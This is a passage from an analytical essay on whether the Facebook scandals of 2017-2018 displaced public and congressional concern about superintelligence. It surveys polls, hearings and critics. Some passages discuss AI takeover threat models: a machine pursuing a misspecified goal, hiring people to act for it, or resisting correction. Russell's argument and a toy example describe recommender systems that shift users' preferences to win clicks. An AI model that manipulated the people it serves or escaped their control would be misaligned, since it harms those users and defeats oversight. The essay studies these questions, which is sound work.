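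Later polls show more clearly that people can worry about AI and still put it near the bottom of a list of dangers. In a March 2023 poll by Public First, which AI Impacts summarises, 56% of Americans were worried about AI, but it ranked sixth out of seven dangers. A September 2021 Morning Consult poll for Stevens Institute of Technology suggests that concern about privacy need not displace fear of losing control of AI. According to AI Impacts, 74% were concerned about privacy, 67% about AI becoming uncontrollable, and only 47% about racial bias, a present harm. The university's summary, *Despite Concerns that Artificial Intelligence Is a Threat to Democracy* (2021), reports that 48% thought the benefits of AI outweighed the drawbacks and 29% thought the opposite.

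People can also say they are concerned about AI but rarely worry about it. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned about AI causing human extinction. That same month, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves or society. It found that 8% worried a lot or nearly all the time, while 71% worried only a little or not at all. If people who reported concern in 2015 also rarely worried about AI, attention to it could have fallen without any change in the polls.

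### What did people think AI was?

Knowing whether people associated Facebook with AI helps show whether anger at Facebook affected their fear of AI. Zhang and Dafoe asked 493 of their respondents which of ten technologies used artificial intelligence, without defining it. All ten used AI or machine learning.

| Technology | Share who said it used AI |
|---|---|
| Social robots | 64% |
| Virtual assistants, such as Siri | 63% |
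| Driverless cars and trucks | 56% |
| Smart speakers | 55% |
| Drones without a human controller | 53% |
| Industrial robots | 40% |
| Facebook photo tagging | 36% |
| Google Search | 36% |
| Google Translate | 29% |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28% |

People were generally more likely to recognize machines that moved or talked as AI than software that worked unseen on a website. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that many people knew little about AI, or that they had stopped thinking of familiar products as AI, a tendency researchers call the "AI effect".

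Some respondents may not have read the list carefully. Zhang and Dafoe asked another group which technologies used robotics, and only 62% chose social robots and 68% chose industrial robots, although both have "robots" in their names. If about a third of people also overlooked obvious answers in the AI question, the true share who thought Facebook's photo tagging used AI could be around half. But careless reading can't easily explain why so many more people chose Siri than Google Search.

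Many people could therefore have been furious with Facebook without changing their minds about AI. A voter who told HarrisX in 2019 that AI threatened the human race was probably thinking of robots, not Facebook's photo tags. A scandal at Facebook would have given her little reason to think AI was safer or more dangerous, though it could still have competed with AI for her attention, as any other news story could.

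The finding is a bigger problem for the reframing account. The public's fear of AI could have survived as fear of Facebook only if people saw the company's software as AI. Recommendations were the least recognised item on the list, and Facebook's news feed, like them, chooses what to show each user. A critic could describe the feed as an early case of AI escaping human control, but much of the audience may have heard only another complaint about Facebook.

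People ranked surveillance and fake content high among AI problems after reading Zhang and Dafoe's descriptions of how AI was involved, so the ranking also does not show that they had made the connection themselves. The description of harmful online content, for example, said that automated bots had spread false news stories.

People might, however, have feared losing control of software without calling it AI. When Zhang and Dafoe asked one group which technologies used "AI", 36% chose Google Search, but 52% chose it in a separate group asked about "automation". A poll that asked only about artificial intelligence could therefore miss some people whose fear had shifted to software they didn't think of as AI.

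## Did lawmakers turn from advanced AI to Facebook?

American lawmakers had paid so little attention to advanced AI that concern about Facebook could not have diverted much of it. Before the techlash, the dangers of superintelligence came up briefly at one Senate hearing on AI. Congress discussed them at greater length in June 2018, at the height of the scandals.

Hearings are still a good place to look for displacement, because senators have five minutes to question a witness and, unlike poll respondents, must choose which dangers to ask about.

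### What lawmakers had done about AI by mid-2017

In October 2016, President Obama's science office published a report on the future of AI. Officials discussed superintelligence but concluded that long-term fears should have little effect on current policy. They argued that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified, namely address AI's existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on later ones. They also wrote that AI systems must be "governable" and consistent with human values, a passage the Electronic Privacy Information Center quoted in *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

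The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the control of superintelligent machines, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), though it might have been expected to object. People who worried about superintelligence were evidently pleased that the government had mentioned the subject at all. Obama's officials left office three months later, so if the White House then lost interest, the election is a simpler explanation than Facebook.

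The Senate hearing "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" took place on 30 November 2016, three weeks after Trump's victory. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired it, called it the first in Congress on AI, although the Joint Economic Committee's *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation* (2016) records a hearing on a closely related subject that May. Cruz asked the witnesses how worried people should be about AI, adding, "does anyone know when Skynet goes online?", a reference to the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft replied that nothing like it was remotely possible with current technology, according to Route Fifty (2016). But he thought it was worth working out now how to stop systems from changing their own programming.

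Cruz also asked whether Musk was right that AI researchers might be "summoning the demon". The witnesses saw no imminent threat, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016). Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University called AI systems "idiot savants" at best. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said general AI, which could match people across most kinds of thinking, was ten to a hundred years away, The Register (2016) reported. All the witnesses agreed it was time to start thinking about the dangers, but they spent much more of the hearing asking for research money and discussing competition with China. Senator Bill Nelson instead quoted Musk's prediction that robots would take people's jobs, Inverse reported.

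In *What Happened* (Clinton, 2017), Hillary Clinton recalled that she came home from each campaign visit to Silicon Valley more alarmed about AI. Her staff "lived in fear" that she would start talking about "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa. She wrote this after losing the election and may have exaggerated for comic effect. Still, her account suggests that the subject already seemed too strange for a presidential campaign before Facebook became a scandal.

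Musk made the most direct appeal to politicians on 15 July 2017, when the techlash was already under way. Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked him whether robots would take everyone's jobs. In the transcript published as e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, Musk repeated his warning that AI was an existential risk and said that government should regulate it before anything went wrong. He argued that no company could slow down alone, because a competitor that kept building AI would crush it, so a regulator would have to make all of them pause until it was satisfied that their work was safe.

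Musk also linked the danger of AI to current news. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017) reports his warning that an AI could start a war by spreading fake news and spoofing emails. This is an early case of reframing, since Musk still warned of an uncontrollable machine but described it using methods that people were then blaming on Russia.

The governors reacted differently to Musk's warning. John Hickenlooper of Colorado told Spokane Public Radio that he had thought about it more than anything else he heard that weekend (*Musk's Warning Sparks Call for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). Doug Ducey of Arizona was surprised that anyone would want regulation "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* reports that when the two governors pressed Musk for details,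 he said that government should first understand AI better.

Musk had told U.S. governors that governments usually regulate an industry only after "a whole bunch of bad things happen" and the public protests. Facebook was about to follow that pattern, but nobody could testify that superintelligence had harmed them.

### AI as Facebook's promised remedy

On 31 October and 1 November 2017, lawyers for Facebook, Google and Twitter answered questions from three congressional committees about Russian accounts. The companies promised, among other things, better automated tools for finding fake accounts. AI came up in these hearings mainly as a protection the companies offered.

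Lawmakers scrutinized Facebook much more closely after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. On 10 April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified before two Senate committees with 44 members between them, nearly half the Senate. Orrin Hatch, a senator for over 40 years, said he had not seen such intense scrutiny of a technology company since his Microsoft hearing in the late 1990s.

*Facebook, Social Media Privacy, and the Use and Abuse of Data* (2019), the official transcript of a hearing by the Senate Commerce and Judiciary Committees, shows AI being discussed as a way to moderate content. Senator John Thune asked how Facebook told hate speech from legitimate political argument, especially when it used AI to find hate speech. Zuckerberg said that when he started the company in 2004, it had no software that could examine posts, so it relied on users to complain. He said AI could now flag some kinds of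 harmful content before anyone complained, and Facebook's staff could then decide whether to remove it.

His best example was terrorist propaganda. He said that, of the ISIS and al-Qaida content Facebook took down, AI flagged 99% before any person saw it. That percentage covers only the posts Facebook removed, so it doesn't measure how much of all such content the software found. If Facebook removed 1,000 posts, 990 of them flagged by AI, and missed another 1,000, the figure would still be 99%, even though the software had found fewer than half of the posts.

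Zuckerberg admitted that hate speech was harder because software would need to understand slurs and nuances in many languages, but he was optimistic that AI could do this within "a 5- to 10-year period". When Senator Dianne Feinstein asked about foreign interference in elections, he again cited new AI tools, which had helped remove tens of thousands of fake accounts. He called the contest with Russian operatives "an arms race".

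Zuckerberg mentioned AI about 23 times in the Senate, according to a Washington Post count in *Mark Zuckerberg believes AI will fix Facebook, but he can't say how* (South China Morning Post). BuzzFeed News' *Why Facebook Will Never Fully Solve Its Problems With AI* calls this habit "AI solutionism" and accuses him of using future software to avoid responsibility for present harm. The accusation seems fair on hate speech, where he was asking senators to wait up to ten years. It is less fair to his answer as a whole, because he also promised to have more than 20,000 people working on security and content review by the end of the year.

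Scientific American's *Can AI Really Solve Facebook's Problems?* (2018) reports that some lawmakers doubted the remedy, but mostly because they feared the software would be biased. Senator Gary Peters came closer to the older worry about advanced AI when he asked how Facebook would make its AI transparent. Zuckerberg conceded that many of its systems made decisions in ways people did not really understand. This is a problem of control, but a much smaller one than the possibility that a machine could resist correction, because Facebook could switch off a content filter whose decisions nobody understood.

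The next day Zuckerberg appeared before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, whose leaders opened with privacy and elections. According to the committee's transcript, *Facebook* (2018), its chairman, Greg Walden, also reminded members that one subcommittee would meet later that day about the opioid crisis, and that another would discuss Puerto Rico's electricity supply after the previous year's hurricanes. Without the Facebook hearing, the committee would still have had plenty of other work to do before it turned to superintelligence.

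Facebook's hearings continued on 5 September 2018, when its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, and Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee about foreign influence. Dorsey then went to the House, where Republicans pressed him on whether Twitter was hiding conservative accounts. Both companies again described automated detection as part of the solution.

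### Congress kept holding hearings on AI

Hearings on AI continued between those on the platforms, as this selection shows.

| Date | Hearings on AI | Hearings on platforms |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Senate subcommittee on the state of AI | |
| October–November 2017 | | Company lawyers before three committees |
| December 2017 | Senate subcommittee on machine learning | |
| February–April 2018 | Three sessions of a House Oversight subcommittee | Zuckerberg before the Senate and House |
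| June 2018 | Two House Science subcommittees on general AI | Senate subcommittee on Cambridge Analytica |
| September 2018 | | Sandberg and Dorsey before the Senate; Dorsey before the House |

The most revealing pair of hearings took place in June 2018. On 19 June, senators held the hearing recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cambridge Analytica and Other Facebook Partners* (2025). A week later, members of the House Science Committee held a hearing on general AI, published as *Artificial Intelligence—With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2018). Barbara Comstock, one of the chairs, quoted Musk and asked whether people might one day "lose control over machines of our own creation". She called the idea far-fetched but said scientists were discussing it.

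When Brockman returned to Congress, he spoke more urgently than he had in 2016. He said that the computing power used in the largest AI training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, and that nobody could confidently rule out general AI in the near future. He listed three ways it could do harm: machines might pursue goals that their operators had specified wrongly, malicious people might take over AI systems, or the economy might grow out of control without improving human lives. Russell had described the first of these in 2014.

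Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, thought general AI was decades away "if at all". Representative Daniel Lipinski asked Persons and Brockman to explain their disagreement. Representative Marc Veasey asked how seriously to take doomsday scenarios. Brockman replied that AI might change the world as much as the internet had, but much faster, and that the danger could come from malicious people, unsafe technology or the values its owners gave it. Persons warned against letting science fiction exaggerate the risks.

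These members took loss of control at least as seriously in June 2018 as Cruz's subcommittee had in 2016, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Facebook had driven the subject out of Congress. But more immediate concerns took up much of the hearing. Comstock said her constituents cared more about cybersecurity, privacy and jobs, and other members asked about education and competition with China. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, said her own doomsday scenario was a future in which the people developing AI still lacked diversity.

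Brockman also asked for little. When Jerry McNerney asked whether the government needed a new agency for AI, Brockman said that existing ones would do, and his main recommendation was that they measure progress in the field. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI with him, had asked for a regulator with the power to halt development. The company most publicly committed to safe general AI wanted only measurement, so attention to Facebook can't fully explain why Congress didn't do more.

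The Senate Commerce Committee is a better case for displacement. Its subcommittees held two AI hearings, Cruz's in 2016 and one on machine learning in December 2017, which is recorded in the committee's *Digital Decision-Making* (2019). In April and June 2018, the committee and one of its subcommittees turned to Facebook. They might have held a third AI hearing that spring if the scandal hadn't happened. But the first two were a year apart, so six months without another is not surprising, and the second took place well after the techlash had begun.

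Different committees also handled much of the work on AI and social media. The Intelligence Committees investigated Russian accounts, while the House Science Committee had good reason to study general AI and no obvious role in punishing Facebook. Hilgartner and Bosk's limit on attention therefore applied less strictly to Congress as a whole than to any one committee. Members and staff could still run short of time, especially since they sent Facebook alone over 2,000 written questions after Zuckerberg's two hearings, according to the company's reply to the Senate.

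Facebook's troubles even gave supporters of AI legislation a chance to promote it. After Zuckerberg testified, John Delaney and Pete Olson, who led the AI Caucus in the House, said in a caucus statement that his many references to AI should remind Congress how important the technology was becoming. They urged colleagues to support their FUTURE of AI Act, which would set up a federal advisory committee. They had introduced the bill in December 2017, before the Cambridge Analytica scandal. But the two risks they asked Facebook to address were bias and invasion of privacy, and they did not mention losing control of AI.

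Laws about Facebook also did not take up time Congress might have spent on laws about AI. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat at Zuckerberg's House hearing, complained that after each scandal the company apologised, Congress held a hearing, "and then nothing happens". By the end of 2019 Congress had still not passed a comprehensive privacy law.

### Two inquiries in Britain

In Britain, Parliament gave the two subjects to separate committees. The House of Lords set up a committee on AI in June 2017, months into the techlash. The Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee investigated disinformation and heard from Wylie, Nix and Kogan in the spring of 2018. Zuckerberg refused its invitations to appear.

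The Lords committee published its report on 16 April 2018, five days after Zuckerberg finished testifying in Washington. The scandal had not stopped its work, but its members wrote mostly about existing AI and its effects on jobs, health care, data and the economy, rather than about superintelligence. They proposed five principles for an AI code, including that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". That would cover killer robots and deceptive software as well as an AI that threatened humanity.

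The Lords committee also urged the competition authority to examine whether large technology companies were monopolising data, a common complaint of the techlash that the Lords treated as part of AI policy. The Commons committee went further in its final report, in February 2019, calling for a compulsory code of ethics for technology companies and an independent regulator to enforce it. By then the Lords committee no longer existed, because the Lords had set it up for a single inquiry.

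## Who argued that platforms, not superintelligence, were the real danger?

Several well-known writers told their audiences to worry less about superintelligence and more about technology companies. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski did so on 29 October 2016, ten days before Trump's election, in a talk called "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". The text is on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016). The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a TED talk in 2017, *We're Building a Dystopia Just to Make People Click on Ads*. That December the science fiction writer Ted Chiang wrote *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) for BuzzFeed. Another science fiction writer, Charles Stross, spoke the same month at a hackers' congress in Leipzig and posted his speech as *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018). Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*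 followed in 2019.

Readers often conflated three claims in these works: that superintelligence is unlikely, that present harms deserve priority, and that people who fear superintelligence are projecting the behaviour of companies onto machines. Only the first, if true, would make AI existential risk any smaller. Present harms can deserve priority even if the risk is real, and people who are projecting could still be right that superintelligence is dangerous.

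| Writer | Superintelligence is unlikely | Present harms come first | The fear is a projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cegłowski, 2016 | Argued at length | Yes | Yes |
| Tufekci, 2017 | Only that it is distant | Main argument | No |
| Chiang, 2017 | In passing | Yes | Main argument |
| Stross, 2017 | In passing | Yes | Partly |
| Zuboff, 2019 | Not her subject | Main argument | Not her subject |

### Is superintelligence unlikely?

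Cegłowski broke Bostrom's case into six premises and did not dispute the more modest ones, including that the brain is ordinary matter and that physics allows much faster computers. He doubted that greater intelligence would bring much power, that a very intelligent machine would pursue one simple goal, and that it could keep redesigning itself. Matthew Gray answered him point by point in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017).

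Cegłowski pointed out that Stephen Hawking, however brilliant, could not talk a cat into a carrier. He argued that a machine on a server would also have to persuade others to act for it, and might understand people no better than people understand cats. Gray replied that a machine with an internet connection could trade shares, send emails and hire staff, so it could pay someone to put the cat in the carrier. Gray's argument is stronger, because people, unlike cats, will follow a stranger's instructions for money.

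Cegłowski thought that a complex mind would probably have complex motives, and that a machine built to make paperclips might write poems about them instead. He also described the smartest person he had ever met, a roommate who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. This example does not help his argument, because if a brilliant person can care mainly about a video game, then intelligence does not bring any particular goal with it, which is close to what Bostrom had argued. Gray took the roommate as a sign that engineers might be able to build machines with limited ambitions, but doubted that they would do so by default, because it is easier to tell a machine to maximise something than to specify how lazy it should be.

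Cegłowski's objections to the idea of AI self-improvement were better. He said in 2016 that AI was succeeding because engineers poured huge amounts of data into fairly simple neural networks. These networks contained no obvious part that a machine could adjust to make itself cleverer. He also expected an AI to need a long childhood among people. Gray answered the point about childhood by comparing a doctor's experience with a program's. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has seen 100,000. Britain's National Health Service sees about that many in 3.6 hours, so a program trained on one year of its records would have the equivalent of roughly 50,000 years of practice.

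A year later, AlphaGo Zero became the world's best Go player after only days of training, which is evidence against Cegłowski's view that an AI must develop at a human pace. This evidence is limited because Go has fixed rules and a program can practice by playing against itself as many times as needed, which isn't possible with politics or medicine.

Chiang and Stross spent little time on whether superintelligence was possible. Chiang noted that AlphaGo Zero's methods were no use for physical tasks such as walking into a kitchen and scrambling eggs. Stross said that believers in runaway AI relied on several steps at which "a miracle happens", and that he saw little evidence of human-like, self-directed machines arriving soon. These remarks are mostly about timing. Chiang made a fuller case years later in *The New Yorker*. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears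 on Ezra Klein Show*, he argued there that the idea of an intelligence explosion becomes less plausible the more one examines its assumptions.

Cegłowski conceded that nobody knew how much smarter than people a mind could be. He also complained that believers multiply enormous numbers of future lives by tiny probabilities and so talk themselves into ignoring everything else. That is a reasonable complaint about some of Bostrom's calculations, but it applies only if the probability is tiny, and Cegłowski's arguments give more reason to think the probability is uncertain than that it is tiny.

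### Should present harms come first?

Tufekci opened her talk by saying that the Terminator might be worth considering but was "a distant threat". She argued that people should most fear how the powerful would use AI to control and manipulate them. She compared online advertising to the sweets that supermarkets place by the checkout at a child's eye level. A supermarket has limited room there and must show every child the same sweets, whereas a platform can look for each person's weakness and exploit it on a private screen.

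Her main example was software that sells trips to Las Vegas. It might learn from past customers that people with bipolar disorder spend freely as they enter a manic phase, and target them with advertisements without anyone at the company realising. When she gave this example to computer scientists, one told her he had predicted the onset of mania from social media posts. He had not published the result and did not know what his program was detecting.

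Tufekci had better evidence that a platform can affect elections. In 2010 Facebook experimented on 61 million Americans by showing some of them an election-day message with pictures of friends who had voted. The pictures brought out an extra 340,000 voters, about one for every 180 people in the experiment. She compared this with the roughly 100,000 votes that, by her account, decided the 2016 presidential election. The comparison overstates Facebook's power, because the extra voters were spread across the country and presumably supported both parties, while the decisive votes were in a few close states. Still, a company that showed the pictures only to one candidate's supporters could plausibly change the result in a state as close as Michigan.

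She then told her audience that either Facebook's advertising didn't work, and the company was a half-trillion-dollar con, or its influence was "of great concern". But advertising can be profitable without having that much influence. A furniture shop can make money from an advertisement that persuades one viewer in a thousand to buy a sofa, while a political campaign with the same success rate would still lose most elections in which it was behind. The modest effects that Aggarwal and colleagues expected from large digital campaigns fall between her two options.

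Most of Tufekci's talk concerns who controls AI. But she also said that programmers no longer understood their own systems and that "we're growing intelligence that we don't truly understand", which is a worry about whether anyone controls it. A listener who took this seriously could easily have left more worried about advanced AI than before.

Zuboff, a retired Harvard Business School professor, developed the most ambitious theory behind the anger at platforms. She argued that companies such as Google and Facebook treat people's behaviour as free raw material, use it to predict what people will do next, and sell those predictions to business customers. Because the surest way to predict behaviour is to influence it, she argued, the companies have a reason to move from watching people to steering them. She blamed the business model and insisted that the technology did not require it. Her argument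 does not depend on whether people could control a superintelligence.

Cegłowski claimed that fear of superintelligence was itself doing damage, which Tufekci and Zuboff did not need to show for their arguments. He said that the industry had built a powerful system of social control and left it to people "distracted by a crazy idea". He compared them to atomic scientists so busy working out whether a test would set fire to the atmosphere that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons. Gray expected the opposite effect, with attention to one danger from AI drawing attention to related ones. Neither Cegłowski nor Gray had evidence, although experiments that Hoes and Gilardi ran years later gave Cegłowski's view little support.

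Even if present harms are more urgent, work on a later danger shouldn't necessarily wait. Gray argued that controlling extremely capable machines looked harder than fixing the AI of the day and would therefore take longer to prepare for. If the problem turned out to be easy, people would have lost little by starting early. This is a good argument for funding some research but a weaker one for front-page coverage, which Tufekci and Chiang were competing for.

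### "A devil in their own image"

Chiang began with an example Musk had given *Vanity Fair*. Someone tells an AI to pick strawberries, and as it improves itself it concludes that the best way to get more is to destroy civilisation and cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thought this sounded absurd to most people but natural to technologists, because their own companies behave that way. In his view, start-ups try to grow exponentially and wipe out their competitors while ignoring the side effects.

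Chiang rejected the accusation, sometimes made by critics of AI warnings, that the companies spread them to distract the public. If it were true, he wrote, Zuckerberg ought to have been issuing the loudest warnings, but he was "pretty complacent about AI". Chiang accepted that the fears were probably sincere but denied that they reflected a real threat. He argued that billionaires assumed a superintelligence would stop at nothing because they had stopped at nothing themselves, and that Silicon Valley had thus unconsciously created "a devil in their own image".

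Cegłowski had said something similar a year earlier, comparing believers in AI risk to nine-year-olds in a tent, frightened by their own shadows on the canvas. But he thought the machine they imagined also influenced them. He accused some of them of "AI cosplay", meaning that they had begun to behave like that scheming, hyper-productive machine.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied to Chiang in January 2018 in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He was wary of diagnosing projection even in patients. He described amateur therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, decide that she must secretly hate them herself, and are then shocked when the husband turns out to be abusing them. People can always find some resemblance between a person's claims and their life. Black holes exist, for example, but Alexander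 joked that Einstein imagined stars that suck in everything around them because star physicists suck up university funding.

Alexander also thought Chiang had the history wrong. The theory came from Bostrom, at Oxford, and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who Alexander believed was then living in Chicago. Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers had endorsed it before Silicon Valley's billionaires did, and Good had described the self-improvement part in 1965. So the habits of technology companies can't explain where the idea came from, though they might help explain why Musk and other rich technologists found it so convincing. That would be a narrower and more believable version of Chiang's claim.

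That smaller version would matter to someone who feared AI only because Musk did. Suppose she thought there was a 10% chance of catastrophe, and his warnings raised this to 20%. If she then learned that he would have been just as alarmed whether or not the danger was real, she should return to 10%, but go no lower. If she had read Russell's argument about variables that a machine's objective leaves out, she could judge it without knowing anything about Musk's character.

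Some of Alexander's commenters thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI to introduce the subject. They were right about most of the essay, but Chiang did say that fears of AI did not reflect a real threat, and Alexander was entitled to answer that claim. Others complained that Alexander never gave a positive reason to fear AI. He replied that he would answer a direct argument about AI if Chiang ever made one.

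Chiang argued briefly that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it might as well be a mathematician who spends all its time on obscure theorems. One commenter replied that if it could take any form, there is no reason to assume that most forms are safe. Another added that a machine that cared only about theorems might want our atoms for extra computing power.

Chiang also argued that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity should be able to ask whether its goal was a good idea. He called this ability "insight". The best reply is his own account of companies, in which the people who run them are capable of insight but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. If so, being able to see that a goal is bad doesn't guarantee abandoning it. Alexander made the same point about Facebook. The people who make up the company know perfectly well that offline friendships are valuable, but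 the company has no incentive to do anything about it.

### Are corporations "slow AI"?

Stross built his whole speech on the comparison that Chiang had used against Musk. He told the congress that artificial intelligence arrived somewhere between 1553 and 1844, in the form of "very old, very slow AIs we call corporations". A company is artificial, has goals and is legally a person, and it replaces its employees much as a body replaces its cells. Whether it makes beer or electric cars, it needs revenue to survive. Stross called this instrumental convergence, a term from AI safety which means that agents with very different final goals tend to need the same things along the way.

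Stross's example was the car industry. Together with the oil, road-building and insurance businesses, it kills about one and a quarter million people a year as a side effect of selling cars. Governments have made cars much safer by requiring seat belts and crumple zones. But Stross said regulation fails when an industry captures its regulator or technology moves faster than the law. The European Union required websites to warn visitors about cookies in 2011, when companies already had plenty of other ways to track them.

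He then applied the idea to social media, arguing that the mistake was to fund the web through advertising from 1995 onwards. People have only 168 hours a week to look at advertisements, so companies compete by learning more about each person and by showing whatever holds their attention, including things that horrify or enrage them. He said Cambridge Analytica had worked out people's political or religious affiliations with "99.9% precision" from their posts and likes, a far stronger claim than the UK regulator's later findings support. The first commenter on the published speech asked whether the company could do what it claimed.

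Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* sets out the limits of the comparison. A company does far better than any individual at work that many people can share. No single engineer could design an airliner as good as one of Boeing's. But in 2010 the employees of a company the size of Microsoft could not together have played Go much better than the best player among them, and would have lost to the world champion. A company also thinks no faster than its staff and can't redesign their brains. It has to deal with rivals, governments and public opinion, and its managers can go to prison. However badly a company behaves, its employees would balk at a plan that would kill them, such as turning themselves into paperclips.

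A superintelligence might have none of these limits. It could run faster than people, make copies of itself that cooperated perfectly, and improve its own program. One reader of an AISafety.info article on the same question thought that ordinary minds, if organised cleverly enough, might match a much deeper or faster one. This may be possible, but it's hard to think of a company that has done it.

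These differences make the comparison a strange reason to stop fearing AI. Stross thinks companies do enormous harm even though they employ thousands of people with consciences and answer to courts and customers. A machine with a badly chosen goal and none of those restraints ought to worry him more, and in one respect it does. He expected regulators to do even worse against software that changes too fast for the law, and he warned of new AI systems that would addict people or organise mobs. Readers took away a simpler message. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2018) summarised the speech as "don't worry about AI".

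Stross had been calling companies inhuman since about 2010, when he wrote that humanity was living in the aftermath of an "alien invasion". Futurismic, a blog that quoted him, contrasted this with the economist Paul Krugman's view that greedy individuals were to blame for the financial crisis and were using companies to enrich themselves. Facebook fits Krugman's description better. Stross said that a company can dispense even with its chief executive, but Zuckerberg held a majority of the voting shares, so nobody could dismiss him. A company isn't much like a machine that has escaped control if one person is in charge and could choose differently.

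### Did the essays change what people worried about?

The essays spread quickly among people who already read about technology. The group blog Boing Boing (2016) quoted Cegłowski's talk within two months, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) was still recommending it almost ten years later. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) covered Chiang's essay two days after BuzzFeed published it. Stross's speech drew 767 comments. Chiang probably reached his largest audience later, when The New York Times' *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About* opened with a remark he made in 2021, that most fears about AI are "best understood as fears about capitalism".

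We can't tell from this how many readers changed their minds. People who shared the essays may have already disliked Silicon Valley, and nobody seems to have polled them before and after they read the essays. The wider public would have found the argument harder to follow, because many people did not think of Facebook's software as AI.

The dates suggest that these writers did not start the backlash. By the time Chiang and Stross made their arguments, Facebook, Google and Twitter had already testified to Congress, and press coverage had turned against the companies. Stross told an audience of hackers that he was skipping his usual rant about the evil of Facebook because "I'm guessing you've heard it all before", though hackers had probably heard it earlier than most people.

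The argument predated the backlash. Cegłowski gave his talk before the election and predicted in it that the technology elite's secretive political scheming would provoke a backlash from ordinary people. Stross had been making his case for seven years. When someone asked whether he or Chiang had copied the other, a reply evidently by Stross said he had come across Chiang's essay halfway through writing his speech. Boing Boing (2017) named Stross, Chiang and the post's own author as people who saw corporations as slow AIs. The events of 2017 gave them new examples and a more receptive audience.

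Chiang and Cegłowski wanted the public to stop worrying about superintelligence, and their complaints are evidence that it had not yet stopped. In December 2017, after a year of scandals, Chiang wrote that people who issued warnings like Musk's had never before "commanded so much visibility". He may have been paying unusual attention to Musk. But he was following both concerns, and he thought the one about AI was growing even though he wanted it to fade.

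## Do recommender systems show the failure that superintelligence warnings describe?

Social media feeds show one part of the failure that the superintelligence warnings describe. Companies gave their software the goal of engagement, which leaves out much of what users care about. Stuart Russell went further, claiming that the software learns to change people's opinions because doing so makes them click more. Researchers have produced this behaviour in simulations, but nobody has shown that a real platform's software learned it.

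Chiang and Cegłowski had cited technology companies as a reason to stop worrying about superintelligence, but Russell, who had co-written the 2014 warning in The Independent, drew the opposite conclusion from the same companies.

### Russell's argument

Recommender systems choose and rank what each user sees. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell wrote that their designers typically want to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. The obvious way is to show people things they already like, but Russell thought a system could do better by changing people so that their clicks became easier to predict. He suggested that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the software would learn to make users more extreme. He partly blamed this software for the resurgence of fascism, and asked readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm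 could do.

That October, Russell (2019) made the argument in *The New York Times*, writing that even relatively simple social media algorithms "have been disastrous for democratic systems". In August he had also signed an article in *Wired* with Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg, the executive director of CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. According to CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), they wanted a regulator to organise trials of such software before companies used it on billions of people, as regulators do for new drugs.

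Russell was more cautious in a later article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he wrote that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism. But he still called content selection on social media perhaps the clearest example of technology shaping people instead of serving them.

The reframing account predicts that advocates will cite platforms as a case of the old problem. Russell's version is closer to the original worry than the Cambridge Analytica scandal was, because it doesn't require anyone at Facebook to want users to become extremists. It also adds a difficulty that the flooded valley example lacked, since a feed might change the opinions of the people who would judge it.

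### A user, two kinds of video and two recommenders

A made-up example shows when a site can get more clicks by changing a user's preferences. Suppose the site can show a woman either gardening videos or angry political ones. She clicks on 50% of gardening videos, however many she sees. At first she clicks on 30% of political videos, but each one she sees raises that rate by 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of 80%.

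| Video number | Chance she clicks, if all videos so far were political | Expected total clicks, gardening only | Expected total clicks, politics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 70% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 80% | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 80% | 10.0 | 14.5 |

A short-sighted recommender considers only the next click. It shows her a gardening video, which she has a 50% chance of clicking, rather than a political one, which she has a 30% chance of clicking. It then faces the same choice again, so it never shows her politics. A far-sighted recommender that plans for 20 videos shows her politics from the start. It gets fewer clicks at first, catches up at the fifth video and finishes with 14.5 expected clicks instead of 10.

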